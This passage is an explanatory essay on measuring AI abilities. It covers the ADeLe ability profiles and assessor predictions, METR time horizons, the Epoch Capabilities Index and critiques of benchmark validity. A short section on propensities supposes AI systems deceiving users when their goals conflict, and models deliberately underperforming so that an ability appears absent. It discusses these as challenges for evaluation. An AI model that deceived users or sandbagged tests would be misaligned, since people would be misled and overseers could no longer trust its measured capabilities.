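Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five of Meta's Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and four small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. Knowledge depended mostly on size, so the largest models had the most and the small DeepSeek models had less. The gains from size tapered off. In the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest on nearly every dimension.

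Models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as one would expect. They also did better at identifying relevant information and at mind modelling, even in a DeepSeek model with only 7 billion parameters. The researchers warn that the mind-modelling result rests on only about 300 items.

These comparisons are not controlled experiments. The researchers told the ordinary models to reason step by step too, but limited their output to 2,000 tokens (word fragments), while the reasoning models could use 16,384, so some of the difference may come from the higher limit. The small reasoning models also came from a different family than the ordinary models of similar size.

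The profiles provide a better way to discuss whether language models can reason. The ADeLe Team says the models can, up to a level that varies by model and that a profile can identify.

### Predicting success on new items

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on an item, without running the system. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor on the 18 demand ratings and unguessability, using a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They compared it with a random forest that used GloVe word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the items.

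They report two measures. AUROC is the probability that an assessor predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen item the system solves than for a randomly chosen item it fails, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate, and lower is better. Each row below gives AUROC and then calibration error, both averaged with more weight on more accurate models. The first three rows come from the preprint and the last from the *Nature* supplement.

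| Assessor's input | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Item text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |
| One difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.729 / 0.001 | 0.704 / 0.043 | 0.699 / 0.090 |

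The *Nature* supplement restates the AUROCs for demand ratings as 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747. Two of its captions label 0.811 as the result for new benchmarks and 0.747 as the result for new tasks, but the labels seem to be swapped, because the ADeLe Team's figures for each model on unseen tasks average 0.811.

On familiar tasks, the assessor that uses demand ratings only matches the fine-tuned model's AUROC, but it is better calibrated and takes far less computing to train. Not counting the production of the ratings, it trained in four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The advantage of using the ratings grows as the material becomes less familiar. One would expect this from Hernández-Orallo's argument, since the wording of old questions is a poor guide to new ones and the abilities they require should be a better guide.

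The last row of the table weakens the case for needing 18 dimensions. This baseline used only GPT-4o's rating of each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, its AUROC was slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's and within 0.05 of that achieved with the full set of ratings. A good part of the method's predictive success therefore comes from GPT-4o's general difficulty judgments. The 18 dimensions add most on familiar tasks, where they raise the AUROC by 0.11.

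An assessor that used only the three extraneous features (atypicality, volume and unguessability) reached 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues take this as a criticism of the benchmarks, whose results depend heavily on things their designers never meant to measure. An assessor that used all the other features reached 0.827 and 0.731, so the cognitive and knowledge demands also carry information of their own.

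None of these assessors uses the ability profiles. The ADeLe Team describes prediction as matching a model's profile with an item's demands, but the AUROCs it reports come from random forests trained directly on demand ratings and past results. These AUROCs therefore support the demand ratings more than the ability profiles.

The *Nature* supplement does include a test of the profiles, with a formula that needs no training:

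S = [ (1/19) · ( Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + g^r ) ]^(1/r), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here aᵢ is the system's ability on dimension i, dᵢ is the item's demand on that dimension, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. The formula turns each gap between ability and demand into a chance of success and then averages the chances, with r controlling how much the lowest chances count. Of the three values of r that the researchers report, 0.25 did best, with an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106. This is respectable for such a simple formula, but the researchers estimated the abilities on the same battery and don't report separate results for new benchmarks.

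The formula also doesn't fit the four-ability example well. The separate chances there are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Ignoring guessing, their geometric mean (r = 0) is 0.52, so the formula gives the system about an even chance on an item it was supposed to fail. Taking the lowest chance would give 0.12. Under the formula, strengths in other abilities make up for much of a missing one, even though the example explains the failure by that one missing ability.

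### Raters, overlapping demands and missing items

Only a few people have checked the ratings. Five of the paper's own authors rated a sample of 900 items, with three rating each item, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Their agreement with each other before the discussion averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. GPT-4o's agreement was lowest, at 0.75, on knowledge of applied sciences. Zhou and colleagues argue that there are no correct levels for humans to know, and that the ratings' success in predicting results is also evidence for them.

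GPT-4o was the rater, one of two graders, and one of the 15 models tested. It was also the most predictable model, so its ratings might reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular. The researchers repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company. Predictions were almost as good, at 0.835, 0.809 and 0.739, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable. This answers the specific concern about GPT-4o, though language models trained on similar text could rate difficulty in similar ways.

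Some of the dimensions overlap. The demand for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction has a correlation above 0.8 with two others, metacognition and logical reasoning. The researchers argue that two abilities are distinct as long as somebody could write an item that needs much of one and little of the other, and that the overlap comes from their choice of benchmarks. This is a fair defence of the definitions, but while such items remain scarce, the battery can't reliably show which of two overlapping abilities a system lacks.

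Very hard items are also scarce on some scales. The dominant slice has 1,390 items at level 5 for applied science, but only 19 for attention and scan and 13 for mind modelling. This scarcity matters because the researchers fit the curves with an artificial point at level 20, where they assume that every system fails, and give that point half of the total weight. The point hardly affects a system like Llama-3.1-405B in natural science, whose real results fall below 50% between levels 4 and 5. But if a system still solves 70% of the level-5 items, its results never fall to 50%, and the estimate depends on the assumed failure at level 20. Some of the published abilities are above 5.

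Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would re-rate only the items now rated 5+, on a scale from 5 to 10+. They also attribute the lower AUROC on new benchmarks partly to the lack of very hard items. AUROC fell most for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710, compared with 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues expect harder and more varied items to close much of the gap, but they have not yet shown this.

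The first version of the battery also contains only text, and few of its tasks require a system to act, see the results and adapt. That was a reasonable choice for the models of 2024, but it leaves out much of what people now use AI agents for, such as working through a long software project.

The strongest of the 15 models, o1, dates from December 2024 and solved 84% of the items at low reasoning effort. For the much stronger models of 2026, most of the curve would lie beyond the hardest items, and the artificial point would largely determine their measured abilities. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that progress has been fast since it released version 1.0 in March 2025, and has asked other researchers to help define newer versions.

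## Influence on AI evaluation, and the dispute over whether machines have such abilities

Two widely cited measures of AI progress now place systems and tasks on a common scale, much as Hernández-Orallo had long recommended, but their citations connect them only loosely to his work. His influence is easier to document in a 2019 paper by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google.

### What others took from him

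In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) thanked Hernández-Orallo for comments on a draft and recommended his book as a survey of AI evaluation. He wrote that AI researchers had "largely ignored" both the book and the 2017 survey, which he called a mistake. From the survey he took its rewording of McCarthy's goal, which refers to tasks a machine has never seen, and the observation that AI had succeeded at many tasks without producing anything intelligent. He agreed that testers should measure abilities rather than skill at particular tasks.

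Chollet demanded that test tasks be new to both the system and its developers, which would defeat a "big switch" program. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, or roughly how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to become good at something new. He expressed this using algorithmic information theory, which Hernández-Orallo had used since the 1990s. But Legg and Hutter had used it too, so I think this is shared background rather than something Chollet took from Hernández-Orallo.

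Chollet's approach and ADeLe differ in which abilities they test. Chollet thought that human taxonomies of abilities could inspire AI tests but should not be a strict template. He also wanted to leave out abilities acquired through experience, such as reading and writing, because enough training data can produce almost any level of skill. ADeLe includes such abilities, and its profiles record what a system can do, not how much training it needed.

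Chollet's paper also introduced a puzzle benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Although ARC was designed to measure an ability, researchers usually report its results as a percentage of correct answers, so the public tends to see an average.

Hernández-Orallo's influence on the OECD is harder to establish. He advised the organisation through a chapter in the first volume of its *AI and the Future of Skills* and at one of its expert meetings on tests for AI and robotics, but this doesn't show that the OECD adopted his taxonomy of 14 abilities. In the chapter, he explains that he and Karina Vold built the taxonomy by merging lists from human psychology, animal research and AI, and kept two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other. To show how little success at one task reveals about others, he notes that AI matched people at Go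 about 20 years after it had surpassed them at chess, and with completely different methods.

At least one paper has used the ADeLe scales directly. *Scales++* (2025) describes a way to choose small subsets of benchmark items using GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the 18 scales, leaving out atypicality and volume. Its purpose is to evaluate a model with less computing, not to profile the model's abilities.

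In 2026, Hernández-Orallo received Spain's national informatics prize. He also won a seat that year on the European AI Office's scientific body, according to VRAIN (2026), his institute in Valencia.

### Time horizons and the Epoch index

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI systems. They fitted this curve for each system:

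p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function used in item response theory, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

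This is very close to Hernández-Orallo's definition of ability as the difficulty at which a system succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues say that item response theory inspired their method, and they cite two textbooks and his group's paper on classifiers. The citation shows they knew of his work, but the theory is much older than that work. Their method also differs from ordinary item response theory because it bases difficulty on human completion times instead of AI results.

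The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for GPT-4o. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula would predict scores of about 79% and 39%. Because every model and benchmark is on the same scale, they can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

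The Epoch index's creators call their method "similar in spirit" to item response theory. Their appendix lists a paper by Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo as one of five earlier attempts to apply that theory to AI benchmarks, mainly to explain how their own approach differs. So the Epoch index and the ability profile both draw on item response theory, but there is little sign that one led to the other.

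| | ADeLe profile | METR time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of difficulty | Written rubrics | Human completion time | AI systems' scores |
| What receives a difficulty | Each item | Each task | Each whole benchmark |
| Result for one system | 18 levels | One length of time | One number |
| Depends on which other AI systems are included | No | No | Yes |

The last row is another example of the population problem. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models in the data do well on them. Their index also gives a benchmark more weight if someone arbitrarily splits it in two, which resembles Hernández-Orallo's complaint that an average depends on the mix of problems.

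The bigger difference from a profile is that both measures reduce many abilities to one number, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that combines images and text. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. An overall number hides these differences, which would matter to a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work.

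METR's results support the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or the environment kept changing. AI systems did worse on messier tasks even when human completion time was the same, so completion time doesn't account for everything that makes a task hard for them. It also depends on who does the work. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

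Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, argued that equal multiples of time on this scale don't always represent equal gains in ability. They used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, then compared it with human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. They did not challenge the exponential trend in METR's plot, which ran until May 2026.

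Still, the Epoch model, which rates each system with a single number, explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis in which two dimensions explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. These results challenge the case for using 18 dimensions. Hernández-Orallo's colleagues can reply that such correlations describe the models companies happen to have built, and that a benchmark-level number cannot explain why a system fails a particular item. I find the second point more convincing, because a single number doesn't show what to fix.

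### Capability thresholds and propensities

This debate matters for safety because, as Kwa and colleagues note, many leading developers have promised to use measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards they need. A rule that takes effect at a "high" level of capability needs a scale that defines "high". If the level is just a score on a chosen benchmark, the developer has set a threshold for performance on that benchmark rather than for capability, so Hernández-Orallo's objection to the word "capabilities" in BIG-bench's subtitle applies here too.

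As a remedy, his group proposes finding out what a safety test demands. A cybersecurity benchmark, for example, might test only factual knowledge of attacks or also the ability to plan and carry one out, and a high score would mean something different in each case. But a profile doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, and the first version of ADeLe had no separate scale for planning.

Evaluation also has to cover a system's propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities, or what it can do. One system may be able to deceive its users but almost never do so, while another may deceive them clumsily whenever its goals conflict with theirs. Hernández-Orallo has given talks on propensities, and his group hopes to extend its method to them by using features of a situation, such as high stakes or conflicting objectives, to predict how likely a system is to behave badly in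 it.

Measuring propensities will probably be harder than measuring abilities. A maths question has a right answer, and testers usually assume the system is trying to give it. A test of deception has to show what the system would do when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Abilities and propensities are also hard to measure separately, because a system that deliberately underperforms will appear to lack an ability it has.

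### Human tests and human categories

Chollet is the only critic discussed here who engages with Hernández-Orallo by name, and he mostly agrees with him. The others address AI testing in general.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, object to treating AI scores on human tests as evidence of human traits. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population.
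2. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so its answers may not be related to the trait in the same way.
3. The trait itself may not exist in the model, or may take a different form.
4. Researchers therefore need evidence that the test works the same way for both groups before they compare scores.

The property they require is called measurement invariance. If X is a set of answers, ξ is the trait and g is the group, it requires that:

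F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

In words, once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing their group should tell us nothing more about how they will answer.

A model can get an ordinary human score on a personality test even when its answers contradict each other. Suppose it rates itself 4 out of 5 both for being outgoing and for being quiet. The scoring reverses the second answer to 2, so the average is 3, which is within the range of human averages in one reference sample (2.89 to 3.66).

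Hernández-Orallo accepts most of this, having rejected IQ tests for machines years earlier. His OECD chapter adds that human taxonomies can group unrelated abilities together just because they are correlated in people. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise describes AI as an "alien intelligence" and recommends methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, an approach close to Hernández-Orallo's universal psychometrics.

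The criticism still affects ADeLe, because some of its items come from human exams, its knowledge levels follow stages of human education, and its categories are ones people find meaningful. The best reply is that a demand rating describes the item, so the test-taker doesn't have to resemble a human. Zhou and colleagues say their demand and ability levels are "not specific to any population". Sühr and colleagues ask for something similar, since they doubt that anyone can define a stable population of language models.

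Measurement invariance is still a fair requirement. Two systems with the same profile should do about equally well on a new item, whichever company built them. If one company's models consistently did worse, the scales would be missing something that affects performance. The requirement is stricter when researchers compare AI systems with people, because the same level has to mean the same thing for both.

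### Faulty benchmarks

Another objection concerns the raw material. If benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended, a method that reuses their items may inherit the fault.

There is good evidence for the premise. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. For 12% of the benchmarks, the designers chose items purely because they were readily available, and for another 27% this was part of the method. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The reviewers agreed moderately with one another, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

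These criticisms largely support Hernández-Orallo, who has complained about construct validity for years. ADeLe also partly corrects the fault it inherits from existing benchmarks, because it rates each item instead of relying on the benchmark's label. If a "reasoning" item mostly requires knowledge of chemistry, the ratings should show this, and testers can use the item accordingly.

But rating a test's items can't make up for items that nobody wrote. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Success on AIME therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers, even if a rater judges every item correctly. Ratings also can't correct a wrong answer key. So I think the objection succeeds against any claim that better analysis can replace better items, but it doesn't show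 that the analysis is useless.

### What it means to have a capability

A more basic objection is that nobody has explained what it means for a model to have a capability. Testers observe only successes and failures. A model may solve a problem by reasoning or by remembering a similar one, and it may succeed with one prompt and fail with another. So a list of successes doesn't establish whether the model has the capability, or even what having it would mean.

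*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes a standard approach from the social sciences, treating a capability as a construct and looking for patterns in the scores. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and the scores should be distinguishable from those on tests of other capabilities (discriminant validity).

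Convergence alone is weak evidence. Sühr and colleagues point out that scores may rise together just because some models are larger and have more training data. The common factor behind the benchmarks might then be the amount of computing used in training.

Hernández-Orallo defines each ability through a written rubric instead of relying on correlations. In the OECD chapter he contrasts this with a "cryptical latent 'factor'" that researchers extract from scores and then have to interpret. With a rubric, testers can check whether a model reaches level 4 in logical reasoning without settling what happens inside it. The levels also replace a yes-or-no question with one of degree, which seems right. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons were four to six times shorter when they required 80% success instead of 50%, so whether a model "can" do a task depends heavily on how reliable it has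 to be.

Such explanations can be circular, however. If low reasoning ability just means failing reasoning items, it can't explain those failures. The explanation is informative only if an ability estimated on one set of items predicts results on another. It also has to hold up when testers change the prompt or give the model more time. Otherwise, the profile describes one test setup and not the model in general.

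### Whether rankings are enough

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and drove progress despite their flaws.

Sühr and colleagues summarise his case for benchmarks. Researchers mainly need to know which of two methods is better. When other researchers rebuilt the test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. A benchmark can therefore be a poor measure of ability and still show which method is better. Benchmarks also let anyone try any approach, as long as the score improves.

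This is compatible with much of what Hernández-Orallo says, because ranking methods differs from predicting what a system will do. Suppose two programs score 95% and 92% on the old images, then 85% and 80% on new ones. The ranking stays the same, but the better program now makes three times as many errors. That increase would matter to a hospital using the program, even though it may not matter to a researcher comparing methods.

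Sühr and colleagues also reply that rankings are reliably stable only among models trained on the same data, which today's commercial models are not. I think this understates Hardt's case a little. The Epoch index covers models from many companies, yet one number per model predicts most of their benchmark scores fairly well. But the exceptions matter to anyone choosing a system for a particular job, since a model that beats another at writing code may be worse at interpreting images.
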